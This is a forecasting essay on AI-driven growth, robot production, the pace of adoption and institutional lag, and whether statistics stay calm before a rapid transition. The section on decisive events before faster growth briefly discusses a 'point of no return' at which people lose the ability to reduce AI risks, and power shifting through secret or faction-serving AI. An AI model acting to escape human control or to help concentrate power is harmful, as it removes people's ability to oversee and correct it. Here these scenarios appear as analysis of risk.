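Here *g* is the annual growth rate of the industrial base, *Y* is its yearly output, *K* is the value of its machines and buildings, *s* is the share of output that goes into making more of them, and δ is the share of *K* that wears out each year. Suppose *K* equals three years of output and δ is 5%. If *s* is 20%, the base grows by less than 2% a year. If *s* is 90%, it grows by 25% a year and doubles in about three years. To double in one year with *s* at 90%, *K* would have to equal only about ten months of output. That ratio is far below that of today's whole economy, which includes houses and offices, but closer to that of a group of factories that run day and night.

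Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, concludes from American industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He uses input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how quickly the industries could reproduce themselves if labour were free. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* says this result holds even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. The method is sound for showing what existing machines could do, but it assumes that robots can already do every job, which is the hardest part to achieve.

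Past changes in growth make annual doubling of the world economy look less strange. According to Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economy doubled about every quarter of a million years before farming and about every thousand years in the farming era. It now doubles about every fifteen years. Moving to annual doubling would be a smaller jump than either of the previous two. But two jumps are too few to establish a pattern, and the older figures are very rough.

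### A gradual start

Even supporters of the idea expect people to do the physical work at first. *The industrial explosion* estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. This estimate combines three guesses, which are that workers become twice as productive, better-run organisations triple output, and the number of manual workers doubles. With gains of 1.5-fold, twofold and 1.5-fold instead, output would rise only 4.5-fold. Robots would then gradually take over the physical work, and the robot workforce and its factories could double about once a year. The last stage, in which very small machines would build things almost atom by atom, is far more speculative. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for economies that eventually double every week.

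Robot production is now doubling about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is roughly 30 times current output, but very few compared with a world workforce of more than three billion. Manufacturers would take almost fifteen years to reach the limit if output doubled every three years, and about five if it doubled every year. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond, but says output cannot grow much faster than its current trend until new factories open.

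### Energy, materials and dexterity

Energy would eventually stop annual doubling on Earth. The world uses about 20 terawatts, and ten doublings would raise that about a thousandfold. If the energy came from fuel or reactors, then after five doublings the waste heat would warm the planet about a third as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide, and after ten, about ten times as strongly. Heat is therefore a good reason to reject decades of annual doubling, or more than a few weeks of weekly doubling, but not a five-year burst before 2041. It is also a reason heavy industry might eventually move into space.

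Binder argues that material scarcity is not a hard barrier. He may be right about total supply, since companies can mine poorer ores if energy and labour are cheap. But a new mine usually takes years to open, and a shortage of one material can stop a production line. To avoid these delays, robots would have to speed up mining, refining and transport together.

The most serious objection for the period to 2041 is that robots may not be dexterous enough. They already weld and lift well in places engineers have arranged for them, but repairing a leaking pipe in a cramped, unfamiliar space is much harder. If robots did 90% of the work and people had to do the rest, the same human workforce could support at most a tenfold rise in output. Dexterity might improve quickly, as the estimates of annual doubling assume, because AI could train robots in simulation and share what one robot learns with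 all the others.

The effect on space would depend on when the explosion began and how quickly capacity doubled. Suppose SpaceX is flying Starship 144 times a year in 2036. If production and launch-site capacity then doubled every year, it could fly about 4,600 times in 2041. If capacity doubled every three years, it could fly about 460 times. If the explosion started in 2039, even annual doubling would allow only about 580 flights in 2041. Regulators would also have to approve the extra launches, and people living near the launch sites would have to put up with the noise.

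## How quickly new technology changes society

Research can speed up without changing daily life much, because people and organisations still have to adopt what researchers produce. Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy as deeply as electricity did, but over decades, no matter how fast AI methods improve. Critics think AI is too different from electricity for the comparison to hold.

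### A speed limit at every stage

Narayanan and Kapoor place a stage called adoption between innovation and diffusion. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a product. A different factor limits the speed of each stage.

Invention slows when researchers crowd around popular ideas. For example, AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this the least important limit on the pace of change, since AI helps or harms people mostly when they use it.

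Innovation is slow when developers can only improve a product by trying it in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because companies could safely expand road tests only a little each round. The problem is milder in offices, but much of what employees know is not written down, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

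Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. They take this as evidence of slow diffusion. But use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so better design can remove this kind of barrier quickly.

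The last stage, diffusion, is the hardest to speed up because it may require firms to reorganise and governments to change the law, which no single user can do. Narayanan and Kapoor add that competition can offset the gains from AI in fields such as law. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file twice as many documents, the case will not end any sooner.

### Why risky uses lag behind

Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Complex models are harder to inspect, so their mistakes are harder to find before they do damage.

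Their main example is a tool from the hospital software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

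Regulation reinforces this caution. The FDA supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act places strict requirements on high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep such limits, so their forecast is partly a recommendation.

Recent data from health care seem to contradict them. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early autumn 2026, compared with 24.6% of all businesses with employees. But the sector includes child care, and a clinic that uses AI only to write up notes counts as a user. The guide cites a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. That share may have risen a lot since then, but hospitals can adopt AI quickly for paperwork and still be slow to trust it with diagnoses.

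### Forty years to electrify the factory

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920, according to Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of work by the economic historian Paul David.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. Many owners simply replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work and spread them across a single floor. This required new buildings, jobs and training, and owners had to work out by trial and error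 what suited their industry. An owner whose old plant still made money had little reason to pull it down. Electricity supplied 75% of manufacturing power by 1929, according to the software company Cutover.

Steam had also been slow to bring gains. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, more than fifty years after James Watt's engine went on sale. One reason was that steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy.

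Many firms now use AI the way factories first used electricity. They give employees a chatbot but keep their existing forms, meetings and approvals.

### Why AI might spread faster

AI reaches people through phones and computers they already have, whereas factory owners had to buy motors and wiring to use electricity. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's "dots", agents that watch a user's email and calendar and carry out tasks on websites. OpenAI has switched them on by default for its large business customers.

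Narayanan and Kapoor accept that access is now immediate, but think this speeds up diffusion only slightly. In the 1990s, people heard about the internet years before they could afford it, and many had tried it at work by the time they bought a connection. Today people have to decide whether to use each new AI product as soon as they hear of it, and they usually decide not to.

AI might also help firms adopt it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, suggests that AI could adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to restructure them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a stronger version, in which very capable systems learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. This possibility is the best reply to the electrification example, because AI, unlike an electric motor, might help reorganize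 the workplace around it by mapping a firm's procedures, writing the software to connect them and training the staff.

There was little sign of this in 2025. OpenAI was sending its own engineers to customers such as the farm machinery maker John Deere to adapt its models to their work. Even if a system could do the technical part, managers would still have to decide who is liable for its mistakes and which departments to close.

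Competition could force those decisions. Second Thoughts gives the example of Uber, which disregarded taxi laws. Firms or countries that adopt AI early could outcompete cautious ones in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with the example of self-driving cars. Waymo, which was cautious, leads the market, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But a car crash is public, and a regulator can act on it at once. If an insurer's AI handles claims badly, customers may take years to notice, and by then the insurer may have driven slower rivals out of business. Their essay leaves out military AI, where the pressure to keep up with a rival is probably strongest.

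*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique, objects to comparing AI with electricity and personal computers, and compares it instead with smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off within years. It also argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI itself. That is a fair point about what AI might eventually do, but any forecast for 2041 has to account for institutions. The critique concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, so the two sides disagree less about the next ten years than their titles suggest.

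### How many people and firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. According to Kent Applied's table of the results, the share that had rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October.

The U.S. Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI used in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) shows how much the wording matters. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% reported using AI in September 2025 under the old wording, and about 30% by February 2026 under the new one. In October 2026, after an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".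 The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so this change seems to have had little effect.

These figures allow a rough comparison with electrification. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows by a steady percentage each year. For electricity in American factories, that ratio grew by about 15% a year between 1899 and 1920. For AI in American firms, it grew by about 65% a year between November 2025 and October 2026. On a logarithmic scale, AI is spreading roughly three and a half times as fast as electricity did. At that rate, half of firms would be using AI by the end of 2028 and 90% by the middle of 2033.

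Comparing adoption rates for AI and electricity overstates how much firms rely on AI, because a factory that ran on electric motors depended on them all day, while a firm counts as an AI user if one employee asked a chatbot for help last week. The essay *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* argues that AI will spread faster than electricity did, but that new technologies usually take longer to spread than even sophisticated observers expect.

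Firms' expectations about AI use have become less optimistic relative to actual use. In 2023, they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, TechInformed reports. In early 2025, their plans for the next six months were about right, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. By 1 November, 25% were using it.

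Other surveys give far higher figures, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the disagreement to how adoption is measured. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weights the Census answers by employment, so large firms count for more than small ones. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes a survey of individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 business owners who had attended the bank's training programme.

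| Survey | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, 1 November 2026 | US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Bonney and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Allen, November 2025 | People in the US who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | Firms whose executives say they actively use AI | 69% |
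| The Tribune, August 2026 | Small businesses from the Goldman Sachs programme that use AI | 86% |
| The Tribune, August 2026 | Those that have fully integrated it into core operations | 15% |

The last two rows come from the same owners, and Narayanan and Kapoor would mainly point to the gap between them. Yotzov and colleagues found something similar. More than two thirds of the executives regularly used AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week. The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) reports that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called adoption "surprisingly slow" given what is possible.

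ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion by autumn 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The latest figure is about one person in seven worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide dismissed the product's growth in its first two months as curiosity and noted that growth then slowed sharply, but the number of users later quadrupled in the fourteen months to October 2025.

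OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users by late September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, and still gave "more than 1.2 billion" on 2 December. Growth may have paused, or the company may not have updated the number. All of these figures are OpenAI's own, and someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who uses ChatGPT all day. About 100 million users pay for it.

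Revenue is a better guide to how much people value the product. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, objected that AI revenue has grown faster than almost any other. Mediasat puts Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue at $17 billion and OpenAI's at $10 billion. At that rate, the two would take in about $108 billion a year, which is a large sum for such young companies but only roughly 0.1% of world output.

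Heavy use of a new technology may not produce proportional results. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to, but METR found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. However, the two figures cover different periods, and code is only one input to a model.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Hours of use would be more informative than the number of users, because a rising number of users fits both views. If the share of working time spent using AI rose as fast as the share of firms using it, heavy use would be following soon after first use, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect.

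Measuring how long firms take to put new models into routine use would test whether AI can do the work of its own adoption. If it can, that time should shrink with each generation of models, even when the developer sends no engineers to help. If most firms still need years to reorganise, despite having models that could help them do it, then the main obstacle has been something other than the technology.

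Another test is whether newer companies displace established ones. During electrification, an old plant could survive for decades beside a modern one. If firms built around AI took most of the market from established insurers or law firms within five years, competition would be spreading the technology faster than persuading established firms to adopt it could.

According to Second Thoughts, the essay depends on a prediction that AI will not quickly become general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and on a choice by people to keep it under close supervision. The choice is easier to observe, since it shows in whether hospitals, banks and courts keep a person who approves each important decision. If many removed that person within a year or two of a new model's release, the argument about safety-critical uses would fail.

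Narayanan and Kapoor are developing a project to detect when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. If agents reach that point and little changes for years, that would support their view that AI will change society slowly. They acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They expect that if they are wrong, they will be completely wrong, because their view and the view that change will be rapid rest on different accounts of cause and effect.

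### Institutions that keep their own calendars

Asymmetric acceleration means technology speeds up while the institutions that have to respond to it do not. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. ChatGPT came out halfway through that period, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. If technology moved at ten times its ordinary pace and a law still took 40 months, about 33 years' worth of change would happen in that time.

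Election dates are fixed on purpose, because a government that could postpone an election whenever events moved quickly would be hard to remove. Americans will elect a president three times between the end of 2031 and the end of 2041. If all the acceleration fell in the last three of those years, voters would have only the 2040 election in which to judge how the government was handling 30 years' worth of new technology.

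Courts mostly rule on things that have already happened. If technology advanced at ten times its ordinary pace and a lawsuit over an AI product took four years to reach a final appeal, the product would by then be out of date by the equivalent of forty years of ordinary progress. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, but those settle little about what the law permits. Schooling is even slower, since a child who starts at six in 2031 will leave at 18 in 2043. AI tutors could change her lessons very quickly, but the adults who chose her subjects would have had to guess what would be useful after the period this forecast covers.

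Some of these schedules can speed up in an emergency. In March 2020 the US Congress agreed on about $2 trillion of pandemic relief in under two weeks. But handing out money is easier than deciding who should be responsible for an AI system's mistakes, and legislators who rush a complicated law may have to fix it later.

### How far social change could be compressed

Changes that need only a purchase can speed up much more than those that need new organisations, laws or generations. The factors below are rough estimates for a period of very fast technological progress.

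| What the change needs | Example | Ordinary time | Time if technology is much faster | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A purchase | A fifth of adults start using a new digital tool | 3 years | 4 months to 1 year | 3 to 10 |
| A new organisation | An insurance industry rebuilds itself around AI | 10 years | 2 to 5.5 years | 2 to 5 |
| A new law | A legislature regulates a new technology | 3 years | 1 to 3 years | 1 to 3 |
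| A new generation | Most adults have grown up with the technology | About 50 years | About 50 years | 1 |

The purchase estimate starts from personal computers, which reached 20% of American adults three years after the first mass-market product. Generative AI reached 40% within two years, about three times the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more and that people may have used it for more hours. Both points are sound, but software that runs on devices people already own could spread even faster. Anything that needs a new machine, such as a household robot, could spread only as fast as factories made the machines.

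Suppose an established insurance company needs three years to design new procedures, three to retrain and negotiate with its staff, and four for old contracts to expire and old computer systems to be replaced. If AI made the design work instant and halved the retraining, the change would still take five and a half years instead of ten. A new company has no old systems to wait for and might need only two years to get a licence and attract customers. The industry's speed of change would then depend on how easily customers and regulators let new companies replace old ones.

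AI can help draft a law, compare it with existing ones and summarise thousands of public comments. Legislators still have to negotiate and vote, and those affected need time to comply. A threefold speed-up is plausible when most parties want the law, but if a powerful group opposes it, AI will help that group write objections too.

Generational change hardly speeds up. People who were under ten when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 will make up only about a sixth of American adults at the end of 2041. The other five sixths will have formed many of their habits and ideas about work before ChatGPT existed.

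## The case for a calm period before a rapid transition

If firms, laws and generations change slowly, the 2030s could look ordinary for years even as AI takes over more and more research. In this scenario, economic and social statistics stay near trend and then change very quickly, so governments that wait for a clear signal in them will have little time to act.

### Four futures that start out alike

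Three other futures could look similar at first. Under steady acceleration, growth rises a little every year, so people can see the change long before it is large. On a plateau, AI stops improving much and the statistics stay near trend permanently. Under slow diffusion, AI keeps changing the economy for decades, as electricity did, but growth never jumps. The growth rates below illustrate each future and are not forecasts.

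| Future | Growth in 2031 | Growth in 2036 | Growth in 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm before a transition | 2.5% | 3% | 20% |
| Steady acceleration | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| Plateau | 2.5% | 2% | 2% |
| Slow diffusion | 2.5% | 3% | 3.5% |

A growth rate of 3% in 2036 would rule out steady acceleration, but it would not show whether a transition was five years away or never coming.

The case for the scenario has four premises:

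1. AI shows up late in aggregate statistics.
2. The last steps that people still have to do limit the speed of research.
3. Results in physical fields arrive late, because hardware and trials take years.
4. Once AI can do the remaining steps, several fields speed up together.

### Why the statistics would lag

A small industry can grow very fast without noticeably affecting overall economic growth. OpenAI and Anthropic have combined revenue equal to roughly 0.1% of world output. If the AI industry started at that size and tripled every year, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second, 1.8 in the third and 5.4 in the fourth. Economists would struggle to detect its effect in the first year but would easily see it by the fourth, even though the industry had grown at the same rate throughout. The real effect would be somewhat smaller, because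 some spending on AI would replace spending on other things.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson give another reason for a delay in their account of what they call the productivity J-curve. Before firms can benefit fully from a major technology, they have to redesign their procedures and retrain their staff. Statisticians count the hours this takes, but mostly don't count the new procedures as output. If a firm moves ten of its 100 employees from serving customers to redesigning its work, its measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten are building something valuable. Once the new procedures are in use, output rises without any measured investment to explain it, so measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity.

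Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be about 16% higher if the missing investment that accompanied computer hardware and software were counted.

But the J-curve can explain a few quiet years much better than a quiet decade. Unmeasured investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of total output. To lower measured growth by one percentage point a year for ten years, that share would have to rise by almost ten percentage points.

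### How the last human steps hold research back

Under Amdahl's law, the share of a project that cannot be sped up limits the speed of the whole, which explains how steady automation could lead to a sudden acceleration. This could happen if the share of the research timetable done by people starts at 90% and falls evenly to zero over 15 years, while AI does each automated step 100 times faster.

| Year | Share of the old timetable left to people | Speed of research | Years of progress so far |
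|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.1 times | 0 |
| 5 | 60% | 1.7 times | 7 |
| 10 | 30% | 3.3 times | 18 |
| 13 | 12% | 7.8 times | 33 |
| 15 | 0% | 100 times | 76 |

The first ten years bring 18 years' worth of progress, while the last two bring 43, most of it in the final year. Yet automation proceeds at a steady pace, with AI automating another six percentage points of the timetable each year. This makes little difference in the first year, because people still do 84% of the work, but in the last year it removes the only steps that were holding research back.

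If automation stops with 12% of research work still to be automated, the rapid transition never comes. Research stays 7.8 times faster than it used to be, and even infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 8.3. Until year 13, research would move at the same speed whether automation was going to stop there or continue. The remaining 12% could easily be the hardest part to automate, such as deciding which result to trust or repairing unfamiliar equipment.

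The break also depends on how much faster AI is than people. If AI did each step only ten times as fast as people, research would move 4.8 times as fast in year 13 and ten times as fast in year 15. That would be a large change, but people would have much more warning.

Researchers would hardly call the first ten years calm, since their field would be moving more than three times as fast by the end. The example therefore supports a calm in economic statistics better than one in laboratories. METR's guess that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast already matches year 5 of the example. If AI took over the rest of the company's research at the example's rate, year 15 would be 2036. This comparison is very rough, and most other fields are much further behind.

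### Whether several fields would move together

Long hardware cycles can delay an abrupt change without making it more gradual. Suppose that drug discovery became ten times as productive at the end of 2033 and every new drug still needed eight years of trials and review. Approvals would continue at their old rate until the end of 2041 and then rise tenfold, provided hospitals and regulators could handle ten times as many trials. If they could handle only twice as many, approvals would only double.

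The delays also differ between fields. A mathematician can use a new proof within days, but a new quantum chip may take years to build and a new drug may take even longer. An AI advance that reached every field in 2033 would therefore produce results spread over most of a decade. This weakens the whole scenario, because the hardware cycles that make a calm period plausible also make it less likely that several fields will change at once.

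The fields could still speed up together at the research stage. Biologists and quantum engineers both have to choose experiments, interpret surprising results and work out why a machine has failed. An AI system that learned to do this well in one field could probably do much of it in the other. But better judgement would not make cells divide faster or shorten the distance to Mars, so the products would still arrive at different times.

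### Decisive events before faster growth

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that the most important events might happen before economic growth speeds up at all. His concern is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He expects this loss to be more gradual than sudden. AI could cause both this loss and faster growth, but through different abilities and after different delays, so he sees no reason to expect them at the same time.

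AI could shift the balance of power before it speeds up economic growth, partly because of cost. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for that, but it might still be worth the money to a political faction that wanted advice on taking power. New factories also take years to build, while a political or military takeover can be much quicker. Finally, rival superpowers could keep their best AI secret instead of selling it, which would hold growth down while the balance of power changed.

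Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not clearly pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison, and estimates of world output that far back are very rough. The precedent is good evidence that output can be a poor measure of who holds power, but the period was not calm for people living through the Spanish conquest of Mexico.

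The same distinction applies to Kokotajlo's scenarios for AI. In one of them, firms are still adopting technology that is several years old when far more powerful AI arrives, and annual growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%. By then people are already alarmed, because weaker AI has been very profitable and research has visibly sped up. Kokotajlo also accepts that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth, or years after it.

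### Yudkowsky and Christiano on visible warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks GDP may stay on trend until very late, partly because laws and licensing keep new technology out of large parts of the economy, such as housing and medicine. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, expects very powerful AI to come before overwhelmingly powerful AI and to visibly disrupt growth.

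Christiano defines a slow transition as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, far above anything in the history of the world economy. If output first doubled in a single year during 2041, the four-year doubling would have to start by the end of 2036. On Christiano's view, people would therefore have at least four years of unmistakable warning.

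Much of the disagreement is about whether firms can put one generation of AI to work before the next one arrives. Suppose the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months. If firms need three years to put a model into routine use, the best models will by then handle tasks about 500 times as long as that model can, and economic growth may not have risen yet. If firms need only six months, the best models will handle tasks less than three times as long, and each generation will have time to affect the economy. Christiano has argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. American firms are taking up AI faster than factories took up electricity, which supports his view, but most of them still use it lightly.

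Christiano and Yudkowsky could each find support for their views in the economy of 2026. Christiano can cite AI companies' revenue as a sign that weaker AI is already valuable, and Yudkowsky can cite total output, which has stayed within its usual range.

### Which effects might come first

Some possible futures fall between these positions, with AI first changing society in ways that GDP hardly measures. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three paths. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces extremely advanced systems. On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI raises growth and speeds up research across many sectors before it starts to improve itself rapidly. On the "epistemics first" path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate.

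The "epistemics first" path could easily look like a calm period. If most voters got their news from a free AI assistant, politics might change a great deal while output and employment stayed near trend. People might then enter a later transition better informed than they are today, or badly misled, depending on how well the assistants worked.

Forethought doubts the silent path, partly because today's systems already seem close to being able to transform some parts of life, and partly because technology seldom advances in large jumps. The second reason is a good objection to a sudden breakthrough, but it doesn't apply to the 15-year example, where the break comes from perfectly even automation. The first applies to both, because research that moved three times as fast for several years would probably change something that people noticed.

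### The American economy in 2026

Total output shows little sign of a transition so far. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The third-quarter rate was the fastest in three years, but growth often swings this much, as Brown (2026) shows in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. It was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth.

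The figure may also change with the next estimate, due on 23 December. The first estimate was 3.4%, and The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes much of the increase to new data on software prices. When a revision can change the growth estimate by almost a percentage point, economists cannot detect a half-point effect of AI in a single quarter.

AI contributed to growth, but mainly because companies were spending so much on it. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports that business spending on equipment rose at an annual rate of 21.8%. Prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier. If AI were already making the whole economy much more productive, it should be easing inflation, though tariffs and the war with Iran have also pushed prices up. This complicates the first premise, since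 spending on AI shows up in GDP years before most of the gains from using it.

Productivity, or output per hour, is a more direct test. In US nonfarm businesses it rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports average growth of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. So productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but the improvement began about three years before ChatGPT came out, and growth in the latest year was no higher than the average since 2019.

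The share of output that goes to workers fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share had been falling long before AI could have had much effect, although AI replacing labour would also lower it.

US unemployment looks even less like the start of a transition. It fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment can fall without any hiring because retirements and the government's immigration crackdown are shrinking the workforce. The overall rate also doesn't show that young people have found it very hard to get jobs.

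For now, AI is also creating jobs in building its infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier. Construction firms added 95,000 jobs between January and October, and factories added 101,000. If AI replaced a similar number of office workers over the same period, total employment would barely change.

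### An industry in turmoil

The AI industry was far from calm. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, puts Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue at $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. He also cites forecasts that the largest American technology companies could invest a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030. Most of the big cloud companies now invest more cash than their operations generate, so they are borrowing to cover the difference.

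In November 2026 investors began to doubt that this spending would pay off. AI shares fell after midterm voters backed limits on data centres, as Stanciuc reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Anthropic raised $91 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Within a week its shares fell as much as 11% below their initial price. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that an index of chip companies had fallen more than 43% from its June record.

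Croucher thinks the crash mainly reflects how companies have paid for AI. That is plausible, because high interest rates, heavy debt and a scandal at Nvidia all contributed, none of which is evidence about what AI can do. The crash could still affect the timing of a transition. If companies build fewer data centres, AI will improve more slowly and the calm in the wider economy will last longer, whether or not a rapid transition follows.

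The Hugging Face break-in, the training pauses and Amodei's call for a slowdown had caused alarm earlier in the year. Mint's *Nasdaq 100 sinks 5.6% in worst week since Covid* also mentions "a wave of cyber outages" in November, but gives no cause, so it would be wrong to count them as AI incidents.

The year 2026 was calm by the scenario's definition, because output, productivity and unemployment all stayed within their usual ranges. It wasn't calm in the ordinary sense, because there was alarm about AI. This combination of alarm and normal growth resembled the years before a transition in Kokotajlo's scenario more than it resembled the silent path. But 2026 would probably have looked the same if AI were about to reach a plateau after a period of excessive investment.

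### Why a calm period is weak evidence

A calm period is weak evidence about what will follow, because the period would also be calm if no transition were coming. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives a 20% chance to a calm period followed by a transition, 20% to steady acceleration and 60% to no transition. Suppose also that the statistics have a 20% chance of staying near trend through 2031 under steady acceleration, and a 95% chance under either of the other two scenarios.

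If the statistics are still near trend at the end of 2031, the forecaster should raise the chance of a calm followed by a transition from 20% to about 24%, but lower the chance of any transition from 40% to about 29%, because steady acceleration will have become much less likely. Events up to then would fit a forecast of a sudden transition and a forecast of no transition equally well.

Better evidence would come from measurements that differ between the two futures while GDP is still near trend.

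| What to measure | If a transition is approaching | If none is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the research timetable left to people | Keeps falling towards zero | Stops falling for years |
| Pace of AI progress with a fixed amount of hardware | Keeps rising | Levels off after each new tool |
| Good designs waiting for a laboratory, factory or trial | The queue grows every year | The queue stays about the same |
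| Pay for skilled laboratory work that AI cannot do | Rises much faster than other pay | Rises at about the same rate |
| Robots' success at unfamiliar manual tasks | Improves quickly | Stays low outside prepared workplaces |
| Output per worker in software and mathematics | Pulls away from trend years before GDP | Stays close to trend |

AI can produce any number of bad designs, so a long queue of designs waiting to be tested is a sign of progress only if those that reach testing succeed at least as often as before. Technicians' pay could also mislead, because it could rise if fewer people trained for the job. The evidence would be most convincing if good designs piled up while laboratories paid more and more for people who could test them.

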